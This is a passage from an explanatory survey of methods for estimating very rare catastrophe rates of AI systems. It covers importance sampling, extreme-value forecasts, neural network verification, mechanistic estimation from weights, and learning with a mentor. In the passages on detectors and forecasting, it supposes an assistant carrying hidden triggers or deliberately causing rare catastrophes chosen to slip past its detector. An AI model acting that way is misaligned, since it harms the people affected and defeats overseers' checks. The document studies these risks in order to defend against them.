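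The weight of an answer is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the two models compound. If the original gives each token a probability 5% lower than the copy does, a 1,000-token answer has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻²³. A few answers with unusually large weights can then dominate the estimate. To limit this, Angell and colleagues blended the original's probabilities into the copy's and switched to the original after a set number of tokens. They chose the settings automatically on 10% of the requests.

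The method's estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Across all the tests, which also covered flattery and made-up facts, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, with a larger advantage for rarer behaviour. It could estimate rates around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples.

The comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 plain samples was harmful, so it cannot confirm rates far below 10⁻⁴. One estimate, for Microsoft's Phi-4 model and a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, was 5 × 10⁻¹². This is below the assistant's target, but 10,000 plain samples are too few to distinguish it from 10⁻⁶.

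Slightly rewording the question raised the estimate to 1.5 × 10⁻³, 300 million times higher. The rate for one wording is therefore a poor estimate of the rate across everything users send.

The method relies on the less safe copy failing in the same ways as the original. This is plausible when the original detects that a request is harmful and usually refuses, because the copy differs mainly in refusing less often. It is much less plausible for hidden triggers, or for engineering errors whose danger the model does not detect. The method also requires access to the weights and a judge that can identify the harmful answers.

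### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Hydrologists estimate the size of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a much shorter record by assuming that the largest floods follow a regular pattern. Extreme-value theory supports this assumption. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent measurements, suitably rescaled, follows one of three families of curves, whatever distribution the measurements came from. The statistician must choose the right family and fit a few numbers to the largest observations.

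Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this to language models. For each test request, they measured the elicitation probability, e, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They converted it into a score, −ln(−ln e), which rises with e, and assumed that the highest scores follow the Gumbel family. In that case, far enough into the tail,

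ln(share of requests scoring above s) = b − a × s

for some constants a and b. They fitted this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to find the score that only one request in a million, say, would exceed.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent of the riskiest request's probability by the same factor. Suppose one of the assistant's requests in 100 has a catastrophe probability of at least 10⁻¹², and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁹. The exponent has shrunk from 12 to 9, a factor of 0.75:

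| Requests | Forecast catastrophe probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100,000 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 million | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 billion | 2.5 × 10⁻² |

Adding up the risk from all requests gives about 1.2 expected catastrophes a year, more than 100 times what the operators can accept. Yet the average risk across the 1,000 test requests would be about 10⁻¹², which seems to meet the target. The forecast is also sensitive to small errors, since if the value at one in 1,000 were wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the expected number of catastrophes would be from about 0.2 to 6.

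The forecast assumes that the ten highest scores are far enough into the tail for the straight line to hold, and that no new kind of failure begins further out. Jones and colleagues support the choice of the Gumbel family partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. But a test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly miss a hidden trigger that appears in one request in a million, and the fitted line will not show any sign of it.

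Their main experiments used 100,000 machine-written requests for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They usually measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate from the model without repeated sampling. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

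Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. When 1,000 requests were used to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer among up to 500,000 requests, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

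An error of that size could easily decide whether the assistant passes, since the true yearly risk could be 20% when the forecast is 1%. Jones and colleagues also tested only increases in the number of requests, not changes in their distribution. They expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but they never extrapolated across more than three orders of magnitude because checking a longer forecast would take too much computation. Extrapolating from 1,000 requests to the assistant's billion would span six orders of magnitude. To stay within the tested range, the operators would have to measure the elicitation probabilities of a million requests. Importance sampling could reduce the computation needed for this, as Jones and colleagues and Angell and colleagues suggest.

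Safety training does not necessarily make the forecast more reliable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that if training lowers every risk score by the same factor, the shape of the tail stays the same and the forecast may still be too low. The paper proposes training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. The developers repeatedly fit a line to a small set of tasks, check it against a much larger set, and adjust the model to reduce the line's errors, using only changes that lower a task's risk. This could help with failures that occur somewhere in the larger set, but a failure absent from both sets would have no effect on the training.

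### A certified upper bound for vehicles

Arief and colleagues offer a way to avoid silent underestimates by making an assumption about the shape of the failure set, the set of inputs on which the system fails. They describe each input by several numbers and assume that making any of them more extreme never turns a failure into a success. This assumption, which they call orthogonal monotonicity, extends the pressure threshold to several dimensions. For example, if the assistant is safe at 5 bar and 200 degrees, it is also safe at any combination of lower pressure and lower temperature.

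In the first of the method's two stages, the tester runs the system on sample inputs. Each safe result shows that a box of less extreme inputs is also safe, so all failures must lie outside these boxes. The tester then trains a neural network to draw a smoother boundary and shifts that boundary until the region labeled safe lies entirely within the boxes. The region beyond the boundary contains every failure, along with some safe inputs.

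In the second stage, the tester uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of that larger region. Because the network's boundary is known exactly, an optimisation program can find the most likely point in each part of the region, and the proposal distribution can cover all of these points. The result is an upper bound on the failure rate, apart from a small sampling error. The bound still holds if the network is poorly trained, though it is looser.

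Arief and colleagues tried this on a simulated self-driving car following a human-driven one for 60 seconds. The driver in front changed the throttle at random every four seconds, which gave 15 random numbers per run, and a crash counted as a failure. About 1,000 simulated runs, taking 400 seconds, were enough to assess whether the crash probability was below 10⁻⁸. They estimated that plain simulation would take 3.7 months. The number of runs needed grows slowly as failures become rarer. In a two-dimensional mathematical example, 30,000 samples gave valid bounds on a probability of 4 × 10⁻²⁴.

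The method could therefore reach the assistant's target if the assumption about shape held. Even in the driving example, Arief and colleagues supported this assumption only by plotting crashes for pairs of the first five random numbers, and they describe the task as close to monotone. The car's controller was also a standard formula rather than a learned model. If failures occurred within a band of pressures, the supposed upper bound could be far too low. Requests in ordinary language have no obvious order from mild to extreme.

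### How far the estimates are from the target

The table compares the studies with the assistant's target of 10⁻¹¹ per request. The gains are approximate because the studies measured different things.

| Study | Assumption that replaces brute sampling | Gain over plain sampling | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling | The search reaches the inputs that cause the event | Up to 4 orders of magnitude | Lowest rate was 10⁻⁹, 100 times too high |
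| Wu and Hilton, activation extrapolation | Parts of the internal state vary independently, or scores follow a bell curve | Up to 4 orders, with larger errors | The same |
| Angell and colleagues | The less safe copy fails in the same ways as the original | About 1 order | Checked to about 10⁻⁴, 10 million times too high |
| Jones and colleagues | The tail keeps its shape beyond the highest scores | Up to 3 orders in the number of requests | Forecasts covered at most 500,000 requests, a 2,000th of a year's traffic |
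| Arief and colleagues | More extreme inputs are never safer | About 5 orders in the driving test | Driving test was at 10⁻⁸, 1,000 times too high |

Better methods may close these gaps, but checking them will still take many runs. Wu and Hilton needed 4.3 billion runs to establish rates near 10⁻⁹, and equally good evidence at 10⁻¹¹ would take 430 billion, more than are needed for the failure-free test that estimation is supposed to replace. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of the field, calls extrapolations extremely difficult to evaluate in practice and recommends relying more on theoretical analysis of new models. For the assistant, that would mean justifying the estimate from how the network works, which may require methods that use its weights and no samples.

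## Using the weights to prove safety or estimate risk

A model's weights determine what it does on every input, so a program with access to them can in principle work out the model's behaviour without running it on examples. The program might prove that no request leads to catastrophe, which would be a worst-case guarantee. If a proof is infeasible, it might still calculate from the weights roughly how often catastrophes will occur, which is called a mechanistic estimate.

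### Proving a property of a network

The standard example of a proof about a neural network comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had stored the system's advice in a very large table, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights.

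Suppose the other aircraft is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, and flying towards the drone at high speed. The network must never advise "clear of conflict" in these situations. A verifier uses algebra to check whether any five input numbers within these ranges give "clear of conflict" the lowest score. If it shows that none do, the property holds in infinitely many situations, whereas a tester could try only a finite number, such as a million. Otherwise, the verifier returns a counterexample.

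Katz, Barrett and colleagues built a verifier for such questions in *Reluplex* (2017) and proved this property for 42 of the networks. They also found that one network violated another property. When the aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should have either repeated that advice or reported no conflict, but for some inputs it did neither.

The algebra is manageable because each hidden unit follows a simple rule called ReLU. The unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") or zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). Once we fix which units are on, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible combinations of on and off.

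Verifiers skip most combinations by calculating bounds. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two units both output x, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that records only each unit's range can only bound it between −1 and 1. This bound is correct but loose. If the property requires a difference below 0.6, the verifier can split the range of x in half. On each half the difference is at most 0.5, which proves the property. Better verifiers also track how each unit depends on x and need fewer splits.

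No known method keeps the number of splits small for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a violation is NP-complete, by building networks that encode logical formulas. A verifier that was fast on all networks could therefore be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. Like Yao's similar result, this applies only to the worst case.

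Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition includes 186 problems about the ACAS Xu networks, and the best tools solve nearly all of them within the limit of about two minutes each. The competition has also included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and an assistant with a billion weights would be only about seven times as large.

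However, the properties proved for the large networks are much narrower. A typical proof shows that no small change to the pixels of one particular photograph changes its label, and it doesn't cover other photographs. For the assistant, the property would have to cover all 10⁴⁰⁰ possible requests, and requests in words have no obvious equivalent of a small change in pixel brightness.

A proof can also fail because the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to construct inputs that fooled image classifiers that a verifier had certified as robust to such inputs. Verifiers can allow for rounding, but this makes the calculation harder.

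### Writing down what must not happen

Even a faster verifier would need a formula to prove. For ACAS Xu, engineers can write one that compares the network's five output scores. For the assistant, someone would have to define mathematically which engineering plans are catastrophic, and Shah objected that nobody can write that definition.

If the catastrophe detector is itself a neural network, the operators could use it as the formula and try to prove that it never flags anything the assistant suggests. Such a proof wouldn't show that the assistant is safe, because the assistant might have learned to suggest catastrophic plans that the detector misses. The proof could also fail for a perfectly safe assistant, since a single false alarm on a harmless plan is a valid counterexample.

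*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers instead build three things: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that anyone can check. For a chemical plant, the world model might contain the physics of the vessels and pipes, with probabilities where the physics is uncertain. The specification might require the pressure to stay below 10 bar even if any two valves jam. Such narrow specifications are much easier to write than a definition of catastrophe. The proof could concern each finished design, so nobody would have to analyse the assistant's weights.

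Andrew Dickson (2024) criticises such plans in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as its model of the world is accurate. He argues that for the threats that worry safety researchers most, nobody has accurate enough models or could collect the detailed data about the current state of the world that such models would need. For example, nobody can model the human body well enough to prove that a new compound is harmless, though engineers can model a pressure vessel well.

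Suppose the operators are 99% sure that their world model and specification are right in every way that matters. If they are right, the proof reduces the catastrophe rate to zero. Even if a catastrophe were certain otherwise, its overall probability would be at most 1%, which meets the yearly tolerance, regardless of the number of requests. With a proof, the operators therefore need 99% confidence in a set of assumptions instead of evidence about a rate of 1 in 100 billion.

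Engineers might reach that confidence for a single type of plant, but it is much harder to justify for an assistant that accepts any project, because one omission is enough to undermine it. A capable assistant also searches for designs that score well, and a design may score well because of an error in the world model.

### An estimate in place of a proof

The Alignment Research Center is working toward a less demanding goal, a program that reads the weights and estimates how likely a catastrophe is. The estimate could be wrong, but the program could give one even when no proof exists, for example because the true rate is low but not zero.

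The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain with a detector that flags an output only when three conditions are all true. For the assistant, these might be that a plan releases a toxic gas, that it does so near a town, and that it disables the alarms. Suppose each condition holds for one request in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that the three are independent. The probability of all three is then

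10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to observe such an event. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about a million samples, or three million for all three.

Three million samples give only a rough estimate, because a million runs have a 37% chance of containing no example of a one-in-a-million condition. With 100 million runs for each condition, the typical error in the product would be about 17%, and the method would still take three billion times fewer runs than direct testing.

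This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. Suppose that whenever the assistant plans a release of gas, each of the other two conditions holds 1% of the time, independently of each other. The true rate is then 10⁻⁶ × 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is ten times the assistant's target and 100 million times the estimate. Sampling would hardly reveal this dependence. A hundred million runs would contain about 100 gas releases, and if none were near a town, we could conclude from the rule of three only that fewer than about 3% of releases happen near one. Evidence for independence therefore has to come from how the network computes the three conditions.

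The center imagines an explanation of this structure in a formal language, which another program would use to calculate the estimate. The explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to humans. Most interpretability research tries to give people a partial understanding of a network, but the center's approach does not rely on people understanding the network.

Like activation extrapolation, this kind of estimate could cover inputs that nobody can produce, such as a request containing the unknown prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number.

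### Carrying a distribution through the layers

One simple method describes how the activity of each layer varies across inputs and passes this description on to the next layer. For the assistant, the detector would come last, so that the two together form one long network with a final output of 1 for catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The Alignment Research Center sets out the following steps:

1. Describe the inputs by a normal distribution, using the mean of each input and the covariance of each pair, which measures how the two vary together.
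2. Calculate the mean and covariance of the first layer's outputs.
3. Treat those outputs as normally distributed too, and repeat the calculation for the next layer.
4. At the end, calculate how likely the final value is to cross the threshold for a catastrophe.

The third step is an approximation, because the output of a ReLU layer is not normally distributed. Matching the mean and covariance gives the closest normal distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

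A tiny network shows how the method works and how it can go wrong. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer calculates x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and replaces negative results with zero. The second layer adds the two results, and the detector flags any total above 6.

Before the replacement, both results have mean 0 and variance 2, and their covariance is 0. Replacing negative values with zero raises each mean to 0.56 and lowers each variance to 0.68. The total therefore has a mean of 1.13 and a variance of 1.36. A normal distribution with these values exceeds 6 with probability 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

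The true probability is 1.4 × 10⁻³, about 90 times higher. When both results are positive, their total is 2x₁, so it exceeds 6 whenever x₁ exceeds 3. The method calculated the mean and variance exactly, but the probability of a catastrophe depends only on the tail, which the mean and variance do not determine.

Better approximations of each layer would reduce this error, but the center gives an example of a deeper problem. Let h be a complicated, seemingly random function that returns 0 for half of all inputs and 1 for the other half. The first layer calculates h(x) and passes it on together with x. The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, so the output is always 1.

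The layer-by-layer method gives 0.5. After the first layer, its description includes x and h(x), which is 1 half the time, but h is too complicated for the description to record how h(x) depends on x. At the second layer, the method therefore treats the old and new values of h(x) as independent, which would make them agree half the time.

A verifier that keeps only ranges makes the same mistake when it subtracts x from x, because it also treats the two quantities as unrelated. Its bound is still true, so at worst the proof fails. The estimate, however, is wrong, and nothing in the calculation shows this. If the assistant computed something twice and acted catastrophically when the answers agreed, the estimate could make it look much safer than it is.

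The center concludes that a good method has to describe all the layers together, so that it counts the repeated computation as one coin toss. Such a method also has to allow for some patterns of activity that no input produces. Suppose a function is equally likely to be always safe or to be catastrophic on exactly one of N inputs, and nobody can feasibly tell which. A sensible estimate of its catastrophe rate is 1/(2N), but a method limited to patterns that real inputs produce can give a number above zero only when the catastrophic input exists, which nobody can feasibly determine. The method must also avoid errors when a network checks its own activity for consistency, and the center does not have a general method that meets both requirements.

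Accurate estimates are also intractable in the worst case, for much the same reason as proofs. Suppose the assistant acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a logical formula. Finding the catastrophe rate then means counting the formula's solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether it has any. But a rough estimate can be easy. In the center's example, a random input satisfies each of a formula's three clauses with probability 7/8. Treating the clauses as independent gives an estimate of (7/8)³, or 67%, and the true figure is 62.5%.

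That shortcut works if someone picked the formula at random, but it could fail badly if training selected a formula with unusually many solutions. The center replies that training is itself a computation of limited size, so a second program could follow the training run, record why each change to the weights was useful, and revise the estimate as it goes. The second program would then have the same information about the formula as the training process had. The center hopes this would be enough to detect a model that would sometimes deliberately cause a catastrophe, even if it cannot give an accurate rate for every possible network.

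### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, the center turned this hope into a more precise conjecture, the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that every network has a short explanation of its structure that a program can use to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling can with the same amount of computation.

To state it in symbols, let M be the network, θ its weights and π the explanation. The network's input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x. For a random context, the estimator G tries to predict the average output over all x. The number ε sets the precision, and sampling would use 1/ε² runs. The principle requires that π be no longer than a constant multiple of the length of θ, that G take no more time than a constant multiple of 1/ε² runs of the network, and that

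E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].

Here E_c and E_x are averages over c and x, and Var_x is the variance over x. The left side is the average squared error of the estimator, and the right side is that of sampling.

The average to predict depends on a context so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer, as it could if there were only one average. A short explanation can't hold the answers for every possible context, so it has to describe something general about the network.

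G must also be "mechanistic", a word the center has not formally defined. Roughly, the estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that unseen inputs resemble the tested ones. Suppose the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs, and there is no other reason to predict anything but 0. The estimator should then put the average output at 100/2ⁿ, whereas sampling would put it at 1. To answer 1, the estimator needs an explanation of why the output is always 1. The center believes that a short explanation exists if the output is in fact always 1.

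An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. A second version of the principle therefore assumes that every training method has a matching explaining method, which builds an explanation as the model trains and takes about as long as the training itself. Producing the explanation would then roughly double the computation developers need. It would also require access to the whole training run, which the buyer of a finished model would not have.

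Matching sampling would not be enough for the assistant. For an event with a small probability p, the formula allows a typical error of about the square root of p × ε². If p is 10⁻¹¹ and the estimator has as much computation as a million runs, the permitted error is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, or 300 times the rate itself. Always estimating zero would give a smaller error, 10⁻¹¹. The center is counting on a method that can match sampling on every network to do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones, but the principle does not guarantee this.

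Nobody has proved the principle. The center's general argument is that if a network's average differs from a simple prediction by too much to be chance, something in the network must cause the difference, and an explanation can describe that cause. This is plausible, but it does not guarantee that the explanation is short or that anyone can find it during training.

### Results for random networks

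The center's main success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. They drew the weights at random, as developers do before training starts, and used normally distributed inputs. Their program takes the weights of a particular network and estimates its average output over these inputs.

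The method extends the layer-by-layer calculation by tracking cumulants up to some order K. The first cumulants of a set of quantities are their means, and the second are their variances and covariances. The third and higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution, such as the lopsided tail that ruined the estimate in the tiny network above. The method's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K as the network's width n grows.

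Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, reaching a typical error of ε takes time proportional to n²/ε² with sampling and n/ε² with their best method, where n is the network's width. The proof covers units that apply a polynomial instead of ReLU, and it requires ε to be at most about 1/n.

The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 units wide. With four hidden layers, the best versions of the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same accuracy. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. With eight, the method fell behind sampling once it tracked fourth cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The programs often took longer to run than sampling because, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation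 for wide random MLPs*, nobody had seriously optimised them for the hardware.

The results for rare events matter most for estimating catastrophe rates. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that its output indicated whether a value exceeded 3, then compared their method with sampling that used the same amount of compute, enough for 5,695 samples. That many samples are of little use for estimating probabilities below 1 in 5,695 (about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴). At probabilities 100 times lower, around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, the method's typical error was under 30%. Sampling would have had a typical error of about 1,000%, because 99 runs in 100 would contain no such events and the other would give an estimate 100 times too high. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability was almost 10,000 times below 1 in 5,695.

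This is the first clear evidence that reading the weights can beat sampling on rare events, though only in a very favourable setting. The probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ is about 180,000 times the assistant's target. If the same advantage held at 10⁻¹¹, the operators would need as much computation as a billion runs, which is one year of traffic, instead of the 300 years that a failure-free test requires.

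A mechanistic estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so training could also lower the estimate directly. Wu and colleagues tried the basic idea by training a network 8 units wide to imitate a random network 16 units wide. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates became less reliable as the smaller network stopped being random.

### A public contest on deeper networks

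The method is less accurate for deeper networks, since each layer adds to the approximation error. In May 2026 the center and the contest platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which invited anyone to find a more accurate method. Entrants wrote programs that used the weights of random ReLU networks to estimate the average output of each unit in the last layer. The organisers scored each program by its squared error, with a bonus for using less than the permitted computation. They allowed any method, including plain sampling.

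| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Computation allowed, in runs of the network | About 65,000 | About 65,000 |
| One mechanistic entry compared with sampling | Squared error about 8 times larger | Score about 200 times better |

The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) compares the participants' own accounts of their methods. The strongest documented entries spread their inputs very evenly over all directions, which gives a smaller error than the same number of random inputs. They also saved computation by skipping units that rarely switch on.

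*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes a purely mechanistic entry based on cumulants, which the team conceded did not do well. According to jamesrahenry, its squared error was 77% lower than that of the standard way of tracking third cumulants, but still about eight times the error from using evenly spread inputs. The team's stronger entry was a hybrid that ran the network on chosen inputs, then corrected the result with a cumulant calculation for the first few layers. This correction reduced the error by about 18%.

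For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance. The ratio of layers to width, L/n, fell from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64 in Phase 2. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows roughly as (L/n)^K. With third cumulants (K = 3), the lower ratio alone would make the squared error about 500 times smaller.

*Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a cumulant method that ranked around tenth on the public leaderboard in September and scored about 200 times better than pure sampling on these networks. The original algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the permitted computation, so much of the work went into reducing this. 504aldo did not know how the leading entries worked, but guessed that they used a different approach.

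These comparisons come from the public leaderboards and from participants, and the official ranking depends on a final run on fresh networks. They still show that the better approach depends on the shape of the network, even when all the weights are random.

504aldo's program also contains constants fitted to eight of the public networks. This is reasonable in a contest where the organisers draw every network from the same distribution. Fitting constants this way would be harder to justify for the assistant, because the operators have no collection of similar models with known catastrophe rates.

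### Trained networks

Nobody can yet do this for trained networks of any useful size. The random-network method starts from normal distributions and tracks only the simplest departures from them, the low-order cumulants. This works because random weights mix many small influences together. Training instead selects useful combinations of weights, so the joint activity of a few units can matter more than all the low-order cumulants, and the method will miss it. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the estimator will need information about which combinations to track, updated at every training step, and describes this as much harder than the random case.

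The input distribution is another problem. Wu and colleagues used a normal distribution, which a formula describes completely. The assistant's requests come from customers, and the operators have only examples of them. They could train a second model to generate realistic requests and analyse the two models as one, but the estimate would then apply to the generated requests rather than to customers' requests.

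The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows how early this work is. Its trained networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 weights and a list of two numbers, the center's researchers worked through every case by hand and calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of operations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

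Researchers more or less understand a network with 32 weights that handles three numbers, and their method of estimating its accuracy is about as efficient as sampling. The next network they studied closely has 432 weights, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They identified what several of its units do, including some that track the largest number seen so far. But they could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy well, because most of the other units are densely connected and small errors in the researchers' description add up.

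The center would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling on that network. The assistant, with a billion weights, is more than two million times larger, and its operators need a far better estimate than sampling can give. Christiano, who has returned to lead the center, calls its programme "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

### The detector behind the estimate

Even a perfect estimator would measure only how often the detector flags the assistant's output. Forum commenters on the center's proposals have objected that the detector must therefore be robust, because training the assistant to lower the estimate also rewards it for catastrophic outputs that the detector misses.

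The Alignment Research Center says it does not know how to build such a detector. It has given the problem less attention because it thinks it is more likely to fail at finding good estimation methods than at finding a definition of catastrophe worth estimating. It also argues that the detector can be quite poor. Suppose an assistant deliberately acts catastrophically on one request in a thousand, and the detector flags only one in a million of these actions. The detector will then flag one request in a billion. An accurate estimator would distinguish this assistant from a harmless one that is never flagged, although testing would take billions of runs.

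The argument fails if the assistant has information about a type of catastrophe that the detector cannot detect, or if false alarms far outnumber the few real catastrophes it flags.

The center plans to build a stronger detector by checking why an action looks safe. The action might be safe, or the assistant might have chosen it to deceive the detector. The program would first explain why the detector raises no alarm on ordinary training examples. It would then flag a new action as suspicious if the detector raises no alarm for a different reason. Developers would train the assistant to keep both alarms and actions flagged this way rare. The plan requires the same ability to explain trained networks as the estimates do, so it is not yet possible either.

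Readers have also asked whether a weaker, trusted model would be enough on its own. The center already proposes to build the detector from such a model. If that model recognises catastrophes reliably, the operators could have it check every suggestion and might not need an estimate.

The center assumes that checking everything takes too many resources and that blocking can be dangerous. These assumptions fit some uses better than others. An engineering firm can usually wait an hour for a second opinion, but a system that controls a power grid can't.

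A stronger reply is that the estimator adds most when the trusted model is too weak to block the assistant's harmful actions. With the numbers in the example above, a checker that recognises one catastrophe in a million is useless as a filter, because it lets through the other 999,999. The same checker could still help an accurate estimator reveal, before anyone uses the assistant, that the assistant sometimes chooses to cause harm. When the trusted model is strong, filtering is simpler and developers can do it today.

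## Letting the learner ask for help

Nobody can yet determine a large trained model's catastrophe rate from its weights. Developers could instead change how the model learns by giving it a mentor, a trusted supervisor it can ask what to do. The engineering assistant, for example, could handle familiar requests alone and pass the others to an experienced engineer, so it would need a reliable way to recognise when to ask.

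### Why trial and error fails

Reinforcement learning algorithms learn by acting and receiving rewards, and most of those with proven guarantees try every action often enough to find the best one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two possible worlds to show why this fails when a mistake is permanent. In one world, action a earns a reward of 1 every round, while using action b even once makes every later reward 0. In the other world, the two actions are swapped. As in the valve example, the learner can find out which world it is in only by trying an action that may trap it.

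Most existing guarantees assume either that no such traps exist or that someone resets the learner after each attempt. Others cover only how well the learner acts from its current position. An assistant that has already destroyed the plant can still meet that standard perfectly, because no available action would do better.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied learners whose performance eventually approaches the best possible from their current position, in any environment a computer could simulate. Such a learner has to keep trying everything, because any course of action it neglects might be the best. If a course of action with some fixed chance of destroying the learner remains available, the learner will eventually destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues prove that it ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated",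 meaning that it no longer has any way to destroy itself. The proof assumes that the learner never settles permanently into near-maximal reward, since it could then stop exploring.

A mentor can show the learner a safe action, so the learner doesn't have to try the dangerous one. Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that explores only by handing control to its mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of handing over control falls to zero.

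### Measuring the chance of avoiding catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models this problem mathematically. In each of T rounds, the learner sees an input and either chooses an action or asks the mentor to choose one. The payoff μ is the probability that the action avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds is therefore the product of the payoffs.

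Learning theory usually adds up payoffs and aims for a low average loss per round, which is too weak a goal here. If the loss is the chance of catastrophe in a round and averages one in a million, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over a billion rounds is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

Plaut and colleagues measure the learner against its mentor. If x is the input in a given round, m(x) the mentor's action and a the learner's action, then

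regret = (product of μ(x, m(x)) over all rounds) − (product of μ(x, a) over all rounds).

If the mentor would avoid catastrophe for the year with probability 99.5% and the learner with probability 99%, the regret is 0.005. The learner's regret should approach zero as T grows, while the learner asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds. The learner never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

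Low regret is reassuring only if the mentor is very safe. An engineer who made one catastrophic mistake per million requests would almost certainly cause a catastrophe within a billion requests. Any learner, however dangerous, would then have a regret close to zero. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no sufficiently safe mentor exists for it.

The learner also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor chose for one input is almost as safe as the mentor's own choice for a similar input:

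|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

They call this local generalization. The constant L limits how quickly the risk can rise as the inputs become less similar.

### Too few questions

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which a learner asks for help shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that, in the worst case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is certain to avoid one.

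In their proof, each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses between two actions. They divide the inputs into f equal sections and toss a coin for each section to decide which action is safe there. The other action is harmless at the section's edges and most dangerous in the middle, where its payoff falls to 1 − L/(2f), the lowest that local generalization allows. Since both actions are harmless at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating the assumption. The mentor's answer in one section therefore gives no information about which action is safe in any other.

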